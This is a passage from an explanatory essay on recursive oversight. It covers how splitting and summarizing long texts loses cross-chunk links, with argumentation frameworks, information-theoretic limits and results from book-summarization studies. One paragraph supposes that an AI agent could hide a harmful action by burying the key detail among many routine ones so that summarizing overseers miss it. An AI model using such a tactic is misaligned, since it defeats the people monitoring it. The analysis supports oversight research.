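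An overseer can avoid most of this work by judging each statement once and reusing the verdict, but that doesn't prevent double counting. Suppose the lowest premise again holds with probability 0.7 and each route from one shared statement to the next works with probability 0.9. If the overseer reuses each verdict but still combines the two routes as if they were independent, the estimated probability rises at every step and settles at about 0.99. The correct probability is 0.7 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.57, because each of the 20 steps adds another chance of failure. To calculate this, the overseer needs to know that the two routes start from the same statement, and it can't learn that from the probability 0.7 alone.

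### Claims that attack each other

An argument with a cycle can't become a finite tree, even with copying. Suppose two laboratories publish conflicting results, and each argues that the other's samples were contaminated. To decide whether to trust laboratory A, a reviewer has to know whether A's objection to B succeeds. That depends on whether B is trustworthy, which depends on B's objection to A.

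In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced a way to analyse such disputes in *On the Acceptability of Arguments*. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and it ignores the arguments' content. Each node stands for a whole argument, including its inferences, so an undercut is an attack on that node.

When there are finitely many arguments and the attacks form no cycles, an overseer can work upwards:

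1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat from step 2.

In the text about alternative medicine, nothing attacks the argument that the treatments have shown benefits, so the overseer accepts it. That argument defeats the objection about missing trials, so the overseer also accepts the argument for insurance cover. Recursive oversight can handle this text because each verdict depends only on verdicts lower down.

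The procedure cannot start with the two laboratories, because each one's argument has an attacker. Dung looks at sets of arguments that someone could reasonably hold together. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Accepting only A is admissible, since A attacks its one attacker, B. Accepting only B or neither is also admissible, but accepting both is not, because they attack each other. Dung calls the largest admissible sets preferred extensions, and here there are two, one for each laboratory. The grounded extension is more cautious and contains only what the upward procedure can establish, which here is nothing.

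A single new fact can settle the dispute. If an unchallenged freezer log shows that B's samples thawed, the overseer can accept the log, reject B and then accept A. But the log may be with the reviewer checking B, and a reviewer who saw only A's branch would then have no grounds for accepting or rejecting A.

Cutting the recursion off at a fixed depth produces an arbitrary verdict. If the overseer looks only at A, nothing seems to attack it, so A is accepted. One level deeper, B attacks A, so A is rejected. At the next level, a copy of A defeats B, so A is accepted again. The verdict changes with every extra level, so more checking never brings the overseer closer to an answer.

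Circular support is harder to notice because the reviewers have nothing to disagree about. Suppose one safety report concludes that a component is reliable because a second report found the whole system safe, and the second found the system safe because the component is reliable. A reviewer assigned to each report could correctly confirm that its conclusion follows from the report it cites. Only someone who read both would see that neither contains any evidence. Dung's original framework can't represent this circle directly because it has no support links.

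## What is lost when a text is split and its parts are summarized

An overseer can miss the circle in those safety reports because the reports go to different reviewers. Splitting a text can hide a link in the same way, even if the text's structure is a tree. A crossing does no harm if one reader sees all of it.

Wolf and Gibson made up a shopping example in which two arcs cross. Susan wanted tomatoes, she also looked for basil, her recipe called for both, and the basil would probably be expensive at that time of year. The clause about price elaborates only on the basil, so its arc crosses the one from the recipe to both ingredients. A summarizer with all four clauses would have no trouble with this crossing.

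### How often a boundary splits a relation

Suppose a procedure cuts a text into chunks of *n* units, starting from a random point. Take a relation between two units that are *d* positions apart, so that neighbours have *d* = 1. There are *d* gaps between the two units, and a boundary in any of them splits the relation. Boundaries come every *n* units, so there are *n* equally likely ways to place them. If *d* is less than *n*, exactly *d* of those placements put a boundary in one of the gaps. If *d* is *n* or more, every placement does. The probability of a split is therefore

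min(1, *d*/*n*).

Wolf and Gibson's articles have about nine words per unit, so a 600-word chunk holds about 67 units. The table shows the chance that the two ends of a relation are in different chunks, and the chance that they are still apart after a summarizer merges the chunks in groups of ten, and then merges those groups in tens.

| Distance in units | In different chunks | Apart after one merge | Apart after two merges |
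|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 30 | 45% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 67 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 15% |

When a split separates two related passages, their summaries are eventually merged, at the top of the tree if not before. The person or model merging them sees only the summaries, not the passages. The relation is lost only if the summaries omit something needed to recognize it.

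The formula assumes that all chunks are the same size, that their boundaries are placed without regard to content, and that each end of the relation is a single unit. If one end is a group of units, *d* has to run from the first unit involved to the last, which makes a split more likely. Cutting at paragraph or section breaks should split fewer relations inside a paragraph than the formula predicts, but it doesn't help with relations between distant sections.

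The average of this probability over all relations is the share that a procedure splits, which can't exceed the average distance divided by *n*. That share can be small even when every long relation is split. Suppose 95% of a text's relations span two units and 5% span 100. Chunks of 67 units would split only 7.8% of the relations, but these would include all the long ones, which would make up nearly two-thirds of the relations split.

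Overlapping neighbouring chunks helps only with short relations. If chunks of *n* units share *v* units with the next chunk, the probability that a *d*-unit relation shorter than a chunk is split falls to (*d* − *v*)/(*n* − *v*), or to zero if *d* is no more than *v*. With 67-unit chunks and an overlap of ten, a two-unit relation is never split, a 30-unit relation still has a 35% chance of being split, and a 67-unit relation is always split.

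### Two accurate summaries that merge into a false one

Suppose we split the schools passage between sentences 2 and 3. The first reader sees that schools tried to teach both the history of science and logical thinking. The second reader sees that the first of these aims met with some success and the second with none.

The first reader writes: "Schools tried to teach logical thinking and the history of science." This is accurate. The two aims are equally important, and nothing in that half of the passage suggests that their order matters. The second reader writes: "The first aim had some success, the second had none." This is accurate too. Someone then merges the two:

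"Schools tried to teach logical thinking, with some success, and the history of science, with none."

This is the reverse of what the passage says. Yet a checker who compared each summary with its own half would approve both, and a checker who compared the merged text with the two summaries would approve it too. Finding the error requires reading sentences 1 and 2 alongside sentences 3 and 4, and splitting the passage was meant to make that unnecessary.

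A shorter first summary would have done less damage. If the first reader had written only that schools "had two new aims", the merged version would say that one aim had some success and the other had none. That is vague but true, and an overseer who wanted to know which aim had succeeded would see that the answer was missing. The reordered summary contains more information, but an overseer could not tell from it that anything is wrong.

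The wording of the second half matters as much as the structure. The phrase "the second" has no meaning without the list it refers to. In the shopping example, a boundary just before the last clause also splits an elaboration, but that clause names the basil, so someone who reads only that clause can write an accurate summary that makes sense next to the other one.

Counting split relations doesn't capture this difference. The four relations in the schools passage form a loop, so any cut through it splits at least two. Suppose the writer had put each outcome right after its aim. A cut between the two pairs would still split two relations, the contrast between the aims and the contrast between the outcomes. But in one summary, history of science would have some success, and in the other, logical thinking would have none, so anyone who read them together would see both contrasts, and nothing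 would be lost.

### What each part has to report

Sometimes the reader of a part has to report something other than the answer for that part. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one chunk contains 4, 7 and 9, and the other contains 5, 6 and 8. The answer is 5. If each reader reports the second-smallest number in their own chunk, the reports are 7 and 6, and 5 is missing. If each reports the two smallest, whoever combines the reports has 4, 7, 5 and 6 and can find the answer.

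Two numbers per chunk are enough for this task, however long the chunks are. Finding the median is much harder. If two lists have equal length, any number in the first could be in the middle of the combined list, depending on the second. A reader who has to report on the first list without seeing the second may therefore need to pass on the whole list.

Xu and colleagues divide the loss from splitting into three factors. The first is the fraction of the ideal score that remains if every reader writes the best possible report in the agreed format and the merging is as good as possible. The second is the fraction of that score that remains when the system's actual merging is used on the same reports. The third is the fraction of the result that remains once the readers' actual mistakes are included. The product of the three is the system's overall score as a share of the ideal. If they are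 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, for example, the system keeps 0.68 of the ideal score. Better readers and merging could raise this to 0.8, but going further would require a different split or a different kind of report.

The schools passage is hard to classify under this scheme. The best possible summary of the first half keeps the aims in order, so under Xu and colleagues' definitions the reordering would be a reader's mistake, even though the reader had no way to know that the order mattered. An overseer would do better to ask how good a report can be when its writer hasn't seen the other parts.

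Xu and colleagues also tested five language models from 2024 on inputs of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The effect of splitting depended on the task:

- It made little difference to looking up one value in a list of random pairs.
- It usually helped with finding the *k*th-largest or *k*th-smallest number, answering questions and summarizing, because the models got worse as their input got longer.
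- It hurt when the models had to work out the name of a masked character from a script, because the reports on the parts couldn't capture how the characters interacted across the whole script.

They couldn't measure the three factors directly, so they inferred them from how the scores changed with chunk size. Newer models may handle 128,000 tokens better, which would make splitting less useful at that length. But better handling of long texts would not make the masked character easier to identify from separate pieces.

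Intermediate chunk sizes often worked best. On one set of questions about long texts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 with chunks of 16,000 tokens but only 0.55 with chunks of 2,000. GPT-4o mini scored 0.42 with chunks of 32,000 and 0.38 with chunks of 64,000. Small chunks split more relations, which probably explains part of Llama's lower score at 2,000 tokens, but they also leave the merger with 64 reports to combine instead of eight. Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly small effects on Llama's scores, as one would expect if the damaging splits involve distant passages.

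### Graphs that are not trees but still come apart

A graph can have many crossings and still be easy to divide. In a novel, for example, the chains of references to two characters may cross many times, but any cut through the text breaks at most one link in each chain. A reader who starts at the cut therefore needs to know only who the two characters are.

Treewidth is a better guide to how hard a graph is to divide. It is defined using arrangements that cover the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and join the groups into a tree. Both ends of every link must appear together in at least one group, and all the groups that contain a particular node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

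A tree has treewidth 1, because each group needs only the two ends of one link. The schools passage has treewidth 2. One group can contain sentences 1, 2 and 3, and the other can contain sentences 2, 3 and 4, so each of the four relations falls inside a group. If 100 statements are all linked to one another, the treewidth is 99 and no useful division exists.

When the treewidth is small, an overseer can judge the parts separately and still get exactly the right answer. To make this possible, each reviewer must report a result for every combination of the items their part shares with others, rather than a single verdict. *dynPARTIX* (2011) describes software that evaluates Dung's argumentation frameworks this way. The software works through the parts one at a time, and the number of combinations it has to consider depends on the size of the largest part, not the size of the whole graph.

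This method fixes the double counting of a shared premise, which turned a probability of 0.69 into 0.86 in the earlier example. Suppose each reviewer reports two numbers instead of one: the branch holds with probability 0.9 if the premise is true, and 0 if it is false. The premise itself holds with probability 0.7, so the overseer can combine the branches separately for each case:

0.7 × (1 − 0.1²) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.69.

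The same method works on the argument with 20 layers of shared statements. Each layer can be described by two numbers, the probability that the upper statement is true if the one below it is true (0.99) and the probability that it is true if the one below it is false (0). Forty numbers therefore give the correct probability of 0.57.

An exact report needs one entry for each combination of the shared items, so its length doubles with each yes-or-no item added. Ten items require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, and 20 require more than a million. People can't fill in tables that large, although they may be able to skip most entries if only a few combinations are plausible.

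Someone also has to know which items the parts share before the reviewers write their reports, and the reviewers can't ensure this by working harder. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten safety papers, the shared assumption is unstated. No reviewer would include a row for the case where it is false, so the overseer would be as overconfident as before.

If attacks run only from one part of an argument to another, the overseer doesn't need a table of combinations. *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) proves that the overseer can settle the first part alone, adjust the second part for the results, and recover verdicts on the whole. *Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (2026) extends the approach to graphs with support links and with attacks that several arguments make jointly. It cites a 2011 experiment in which splitting sped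 up the evaluation of ordinary attack graphs by 60% on average.

In the dispute between the two laboratories, for example, the freezer log could form the first part, but the two laboratories' arguments have to stay in the same part because each attacks the other.

### When nobody knows which fact will matter

These methods rely on knowing what the parts share. A summarizer often lacks this information, because the passage that makes a detail important comes later. Suppose the first half of a report lists 1,000 payments and notes whether a manager approved each one, and the second half casts doubt on only payment 617. If the first half is summarized without access to the second, how long does the summary have to be?

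Computer scientists study a simplified version called the INDEX problem. One person has a list of *n* yes-or-no facts and sends a single message to another person, who then has to state one of the facts, but the sender doesn't know which one. If the receiver must always be right, the message needs *n* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. There are 2^*n* possible lists, but a shorter message has fewer than 2^*n* possible versions, so at least two lists must produce the same message. If the receiver has to state a fact on which those lists differ, the answer will be wrong for one of them.

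Allowing some errors shortens the message but doesn't change the pattern. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, proved the exact limit for ordinary messages in order to compare them with quantum ones. If the receiver must be able to recover any chosen fact with probability *p*, the message needs at least

(1 − *H*(*p*)) × *n* bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

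*H*(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a yes-or-no fact when one's best guess is right with probability *p*. It is 1 when the guess is no better than a coin toss and 0 when the guess is certain to be right. The receiver starts with *n* bits of uncertainty about the list. A receiver who can then guess each fact correctly with probability *p* has at most *H*(*p*) × *n* bits left, so the message must have supplied at least (1 − *H*(*p*)) × *n* bits. Ambainis and colleagues also showed that a code can come close to this limit.

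Far fewer bits are needed if the receiver can ask a question. Naming one item out of *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the answer takes one more.

| Situation, with 1,000 facts | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| The sender knows which fact will matter | 1 |
| The receiver can ask for one fact | 11 |
| One message, any fact 90% reliable | at least 531 |
| One message, any fact 99% reliable | at least 919 |
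| One message, any fact certain | 1,000 |

An ordinary summary does worse than the limit because it states some facts and omits the rest. Suppose it keeps 100 of the 1,000 approval decisions, chosen without knowing which will matter. The receiver then knows the right answer 10% of the time and has to guess otherwise. If approvals and refusals are equally common, that makes the receiver right 55% of the time. The best possible 100-bit code could raise this to about 68%, but a person couldn't read it as a summary.

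The table also shows why recursive systems that let a later reader ask an earlier one for details could do much better than longer summaries. But asking only helps if the later reader realizes there is a question to ask. Someone who reads that payment 617 is in dispute will know what to ask, while the person who merged the two summaries of the schools passage had no reason to ask anything.

### Are real texts too redundant for this to matter?

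These results apply to summaries only by analogy. The INDEX problem assumes that each fact tells the receiver nothing about the others, but the facts in a real text are often related. If a manager approves every payment under $500, one sentence can replace hundreds of entries. A summarizer can also guess what readers will care about, so a summary for an auditor would probably list the refusals first. If real texts are redundant enough, a short summary might contain everything needed for later passages, however long the text is.

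*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test this objection. It estimates how much information one part of a text shares with the next, using Wikipedia articles and books published before 1919. The language model Llama 3.1 405B predicted the later part with and without the earlier part. The more the earlier part improved the prediction, the more information the two shared.

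When real texts were split in two, the information shared by the parts kept growing over thousands of tokens, roughly in proportion to the length of the text raised to a power. If a text instead repeated one word forever, its two parts would share only the identity of that word, and a one-word summary would be enough at any length. The fitted powers for real texts ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the texts, the estimation method and where the division fell. Chen and colleagues think the true values are probably higher, because language models miss some long-range connections.

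This result limits how short a summary can be. A later reader learns about the first half only through the summary, so to replace that half fully, the summary must contain at least as much information as the two halves share. If that information grows as the text's length raised to a power of 0.6 to 0.8, a text 100 times as long needs a summary 16 to 40 times as long. In the INDEX problem, the summary would have to be 100 times as long. The objection is therefore partly right, because redundancy lets summaries take up a shrinking share of the text as it grows, but a summary of fixed length will eventually be too short.

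The growth also shows that connections in a text extend beyond nearby units. If every connection spanned only a few units, a cut would sever about as many connections in a long text as in a short one, and the shared information would level off. Chen and colleagues found that the connection between two individual words weakens with distance. Over a long text, however, many weak connections add up.

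They also compared two kinds of language model, which illustrates the effect of a fixed-length summary. GPT-2 keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Mamba compresses everything into a state of fixed size. On passages of 4,096 tokens from the old books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted the early text about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted the later text better. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters started ahead of a GPT-2 model less than half its size, but had lost that lead by the later positions. These models are small and old, and their internal states aren't written summaries, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

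Shared information is an imperfect measure of what an overseer needs. Much of it probably concerns names, vocabulary and style, which help a model predict the next word but rarely affect a verdict, so an overseer could often manage with a much shorter summary than these figures suggest. The measure can also understate what an overseer needs, because a single exception in a contract may add very little to the shared information and still decide whether a payment is legal.

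Summarizing a text is more like the INDEX problem when the text's author wants to mislead the overseer. A summarizer can usually rely on an honest author to stress what matters. An AI agent that wanted to hide a harmful action could place the crucial detail among hundreds that look equally routine, leaving the summarizer little basis for choosing which to keep.

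## What tests of layered summaries have found

Layered summaries of books contain many errors, but researchers can rarely tell how many of them come from links between chunks. To find out, a researcher would have to change only the chunk boundaries and have someone who had read the whole book check the results. The main tests also change the model or the length of the summary, or rely on people who haven't read the book.

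The tests still narrow down the answer. Many of the errors are ordinary omissions, and models from 2024 and earlier often did better on a split text than on the same text in one piece. Other errors clearly come from a broken link between parts of the text, as when a summary turned an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal.

### The first summaries of whole books

Wu and colleagues trained their 2021 book summarizer from the bottom of the tree up. People wrote summaries of chunks from the opening of a book, and a version of GPT-3 learned to imitate them. People then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and further training rewarded the kind they preferred. The team waited until these summaries looked reasonable before moving on to the first merge and later to the whole tree, because people can't usefully judge a merge of bad summaries.

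Each step made its text five to ten times shorter. The model's limit of 2,048 tokens had to cover both the text and the earlier summaries it received as context.

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones.

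Ratings of whole-book summaries were also lower than ratings of any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate from level to level. But the two kinds of rating are hard to compare, because people rating a single step checked the summary only against the text the model was given. A summary that combined earlier summaries could therefore repeat their mistakes and still score well, though a rater who had read the book would notice them. The gap between the ratings thus reflects every kind of error, from broken links between parts of the book to invented details.

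In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The model saw only that passage and took the request for a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was for a dance. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where a detail becomes important only later, and with themes such as growing resentment, where each sign is too small to appear in a chapter summary. They didn't count how often any of these problems occurred.

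Other errors are harder to trace. One version of the model summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* and wrote that Obama introduces Laura, who has advanced breast cancer. The next sentence is about policy in the Middle East, and the summary never explains who Laura is. The explanation may have been in another chunk, or it may have been in the same chunk and the model left it out.

Wu and colleagues also found that moving the chunk boundaries changed the summaries significantly, even with other randomness in the model's output removed. But they moved the boundaries to get several summaries of each book, rather than to find out which boundaries did harm.

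In a separate test, a second model answered questions about books using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones when it read all the summaries from the second-to-last level, and 18.5 when it read only the final summary. An earlier system that searched the books themselves had scored 32.0. The final summary is the shortest of these sources, so missing details alone could explain its lower score.

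### Merging or updating

A model can also go through a book in order and revise one running summary after each chunk. In principle, this should preserve more links, because the model reads each new chunk alongside a summary of everything before it. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with merging on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens.

GPT-4 summarized each book by each method. Four annotators, who read the summaries but not the books, marked every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. They marked 353 errors in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones. When they checked one another's work, they agreed with about 80% of the marks.

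| Error | Per 100 sentences, merged | Per 100 sentences, running |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail about a person, object or place | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Missing detail about an event | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Missing reason or motive | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unclear or incorrect language | 0.7 | 0.8 |

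The first three rows are omissions and account for 57% of the errors in merged summaries. Some of them may be broken links. One summary mentions a mysterious man who introduces a character called Proctor to "Arrivalism", and the annotator asked who the man was. An annotator who hasn't read the book can't tell whether a different chunk identified him, the model dropped his name, or the author wanted him to stay mysterious.

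Merging reduced every type of error except contradictions. We would expect contradictions if two branches gave incompatible accounts and the merged text kept both. In the summary about Proctor, he marries his brother to a woman who appears to be their mother. But even if every contradiction arose this way, incompatible branches would account for only about 8% of the errors in merged summaries.

Chang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to mark errors in place of people, after finding that its marks were about as reliable. Their score is the percentage of sentences without an error:

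| Model | Tokens per chunk | Merged | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |

The two rows for Claude 2 are the most informative because only the chunk size differs. An average book splits into about 93 smaller chunks but only three larger ones. Merging 93 summaries gave as coherent a result as merging three, so splitting a book into more chunks doesn't seem to make the merged summary confusing.

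Reordering could still make the summary false. The reordered summary of the schools passage wrongly credits logical thinking with the success of history of science, but it reads well, and an annotator without the original would find no error to mark.

Running summaries improved greatly with larger chunks, probably because Claude 2 had to rewrite them fewer times. Chang and colleagues point out that updating needs more complicated instructions than merging, since the model must decide at each step what to add, drop and reorganize. *ConCise* (2026), a paper on systems that search for evidence in several rounds, gives a more general reason: each rewrite can lose facts from earlier rounds, and later rounds can restore them only if they happen to find them again.

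Yet when the annotators compared pairs of summaries by GPT-4, they preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged summary's in 11%. Overall, though, they preferred the merged summary by 54% to 44%. Both methods are still in use, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a test of summaries that focus on one aspect of a book.

### Whole books against many chunks

Finding false statements in a summary requires readers who know the book. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, recruited 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. GPT-4 divided 130 summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim against the book. They also commented on each summary as a whole. In the table, the middle two columns are percentages of claims and the last two are percentages of summaries.

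| Model | Tokens per chunk | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Errors in the order of events | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 36% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 50% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 62% | 65% |

(Readers rated the remaining claims as partly supported or impossible to verify.)

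Claude 3 Opus did best, but it also had the largest chunks, so its lead could come from the model, the chunks or both. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo make a better comparison because they are closely related. GPT-4 processed an average book in about 60 chunks and GPT-4 Turbo in two, yet the share of faithful claims was the same. If links between chunks caused most of the false claims, GPT-4 Turbo should have done clearly better, unless it was a worse summarizer in other ways.

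GPT-4 Turbo made fewer errors in the order of events, as one would expect from a model that sees more of the story at once, but the difference was only nine summaries with such errors against 12. Splitting also can't explain most of Claude 3 Opus's errors of this kind, because most of the books fit into one of its chunks and it still got the order of events wrong in a third of its summaries.

Long chunks also led some summaries to give too much weight to the end of the book. This happened in 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries and at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's. Chang and colleagues had noticed the same problem in Claude 2. With 88,000-token chunks, its summary of a novel about several generations of a family left out the first generation's story entirely.

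Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off on tasks with a known answer or a reference summary. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 70B on texts of 128,000 tokens. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Whole text | Chunks of 1,000 tokens | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) |
| Find the *k*th-largest or *k*th-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) |
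| Answer questions about a long text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) |
| Summarize a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Name a masked character | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) |

Because looking up a value never requires information from two chunks, the rise from 0.15 to 0.99 shows how much length alone lowered the model's score. But GPT-4o scored 1.00 on the whole list, so the loss from length depends heavily on the model.

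In the masked-character test, by contrast, the score fell from 0.18 to 0.04 as the chunks got smaller. This is the strongest sign in these tests that splitting destroys information that merging can't recover. But some of the drop may come from having more reports to merge, since chunks of 1,000 tokens produce 128 of them.

Summaries fall between the two. Medium-sized chunks gave the best result, which suggests that confusion was the main problem with the whole text and that broken links or merging became the main problem with very small chunks. The scores can't distinguish broken links from merging problems, because they measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The false summary of the schools passage, for example, contains exactly the same words as a correct one would.

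Xu and colleagues also had a model write the instructions for the readers and the merger, so that the reports would fit together. This clearly helped with finding numbers and answering questions. In the second-smallest-number example, this planning model instructed each reader to report two numbers. For book summaries, it instructed readers only to highlight the key points and themes of their own section. It apparently could not specify what the other sections would need.

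### Putting passages back

If merging fails because summaries leave things out, showing the merging model some of the original text should help. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this on 151 sets of American court documents and 194 novels, all longer than 100,000 tokens. They split the texts into chunks of 8,000 tokens and chose important sentences from each chunk to pass up the tree, either alongside the summaries or instead of them.

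The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. Agreement measures how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's summary, and support measures how well the source backs up the summary's claims.

| Method | Agreement, court cases | Agreement, novels | Support, novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text, cut off at the model's limit | 41.5 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary merging | 48.2 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
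| Merging summaries and source sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Merging source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 | 59.7 |

Ordinary merging again beat reading the whole text, although the model never saw the end of the longest documents. On novels, the two methods scored almost the same for support, so splitting the text doesn't seem to have made the larger model invent more. But the smaller Llama 3.1 8B's support score fell when it merged, from 60.7 to 55.8 on novels and from 79.3 to 72.9 on court cases.

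Adding source sentences to the summaries raised agreement by 3.4 points on novels and 1.5 on court cases. Ou and Lapata's software chose sentences for their importance within their own chunk, whether or not another chunk depended on them. The gains therefore don't measure the loss in agreement caused by broken links between chunks, and may come mostly from restoring details that the summaries had dropped.

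Using source sentences alone worked badly, because they tended to describe a few events at length or include casual dialogue. The support scores don't reflect this. On novels, one version that merged only the passages its own summaries had cited had the highest support score, 78.4, and the lowest agreement score, 21.8. A summary that stays close to the source's sentences will be supported by them even if it misses the plot.

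Ou and Lapata also hand-checked the claims in summaries of one novel. Merging that used both summaries and source sentences got 73% of the claims correct, compared with 59% for ordinary merging and 49% for source sentences alone. The first two percentages are consistent with summaries of 22 claims each, in which case they differ by only three correct claims.

### What the false claims look like

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. The largest groups concerned the state of a character or relationship (39%) and particular events (32%). Another 11% concerned causes and effects. One of these claims was that a woman's abusive former boyfriend became a suspect because the murders were so meticulous. According to the reader, he became a suspect because he had abused her. The murders, the suspicion and the abuse may all have been in the summaries from the level below,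 and the error may have been only in how this summary connected them.

A broken link could produce errors like that, but a model can also invent a false cause while reading a single page. Kim and colleagues recorded the quotations from the book that readers gave as evidence for or against a claim. Comparing the positions of those quotations with the chunk boundaries would show which errors involved two chunks, and would give a first estimate from existing data with little effort.

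A few errors clearly came from combining parts. Many books end with a dedication, acknowledgements or a biography of the author, and some summaries confused people named there with characters in the story. For two books, Claude 3 Opus refused to merge the summaries because this extra material kept them from forming a logical story. A reader of the whole book would see that the novel had ended before the author's biography began.

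Checking the claims has the same difficulty as writing the summary. Half of the unfaithful claims needed indirect reasoning to refute, so no single sentence in the book contradicted them. Kim and colleagues tried to automate the check on 723 claims about seven books, 69 of which were unfaithful. On a scale where 1 means finding every unfaithful claim without a false alarm, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 when it received the quotations readers had chosen as evidence. With the entire book, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus scored 0.58.

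Current models would probably do better, but checking a summary still requires evidence from distant parts of the text. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented content in summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of a novel, also concludes that checkers have to compare information across chapters. In recursive oversight, an overseer who splits up the checking as well as the summarizing may therefore give each checker too little text to find the error.

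### Measuring structure and errors together

The annotated corpora count links but not summary errors, and most tests of summaries do the reverse. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) measured both. They took 293 machine-written summaries of scientific papers and government reports, in which people had labelled the errors in 3,138 sentences, and used a parser to build a Rhetorical Structure Theory tree for each summary.

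Sentences with errors tended to be less central to the tree, scoring significantly lower on a version of Marcu's ranking. A summarizer seems to be more reliable about a text's main points than about its details, so an overseer who checks only the most prominent sentences would miss a disproportionate number of errors.

Zhong and Litman also report that errors are more common in sentences made up of several units, though this isn't true of every type of error. Of the sentences without errors, 69% had several units within one branch of the tree, compared with 89% of sentences with an unclear or wrong reference, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Among sentences that linked two statements wrongly, 63% did.

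The parser placed 14% of the sentences with wrong links across two branches of the tree, compared with 8% of the sentences without errors. Perhaps summarizers go wrong when they combine two separate parts of a text into one sentence. But a muddled sentence could also confuse the parser, which would produce the same pattern even if structure had no effect on accuracy.

Because the parser could produce only trees, the study can't show whether crossing relations or units with several parents cause errors. It also didn't specifically test layered summaries. Zhong and Litman argue that cutting a document into fixed windows destroys some of its structure, so their method for checking summaries divides the source along its discourse tree instead. It detected errors better than existing methods on several benchmarks. The method also gives more weight to low-ranked and complex sentences, so better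 boundaries don't account for all of the improvement.

A newer test uses a hierarchy of questions to measure what a summary preserves. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 organize passages of about 5,000 tokens into main points and details, with questions about each. Other models then wrote summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1 mini tried to answer the questions from those summaries.

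Larger models generally made better use of extra length. Smaller models did about as well as larger ones in summaries under 300 words but gained little beyond 500, and GPT-4.1 mini's summaries sometimes became less useful as they got longer. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements may have caused the model answering the questions to make errors. So a longer summary isn't necessarily safer, even though the theory of splitting sets a minimum length for preserving a given amount of information.

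The models wrote these summaries in one pass, so the test doesn't measure what merging loses. It also probably misses most links that don't fit a tree. Gong and colleagues call their hierarchy a directed acyclic graph, but their instructions to GPT-5.2 allow each point only one parent and forbid overlap between neighbouring points. GPT-5.2 also built the hierarchy from segments of at most 200 words, which makes questions about two distant passages unlikely.

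The causes of error are much easier to separate when the researcher knows exactly which earlier facts each step needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) separates them for an AI agent that adds up numbers over 64 steps with only part of its history available. In one run, the agent made 45 errors, none of them an independent arithmetic mistake. In 19 cases it lacked a value from an earlier step, and in the other 26 it had what it needed but relied on an earlier answer that was already wrong.

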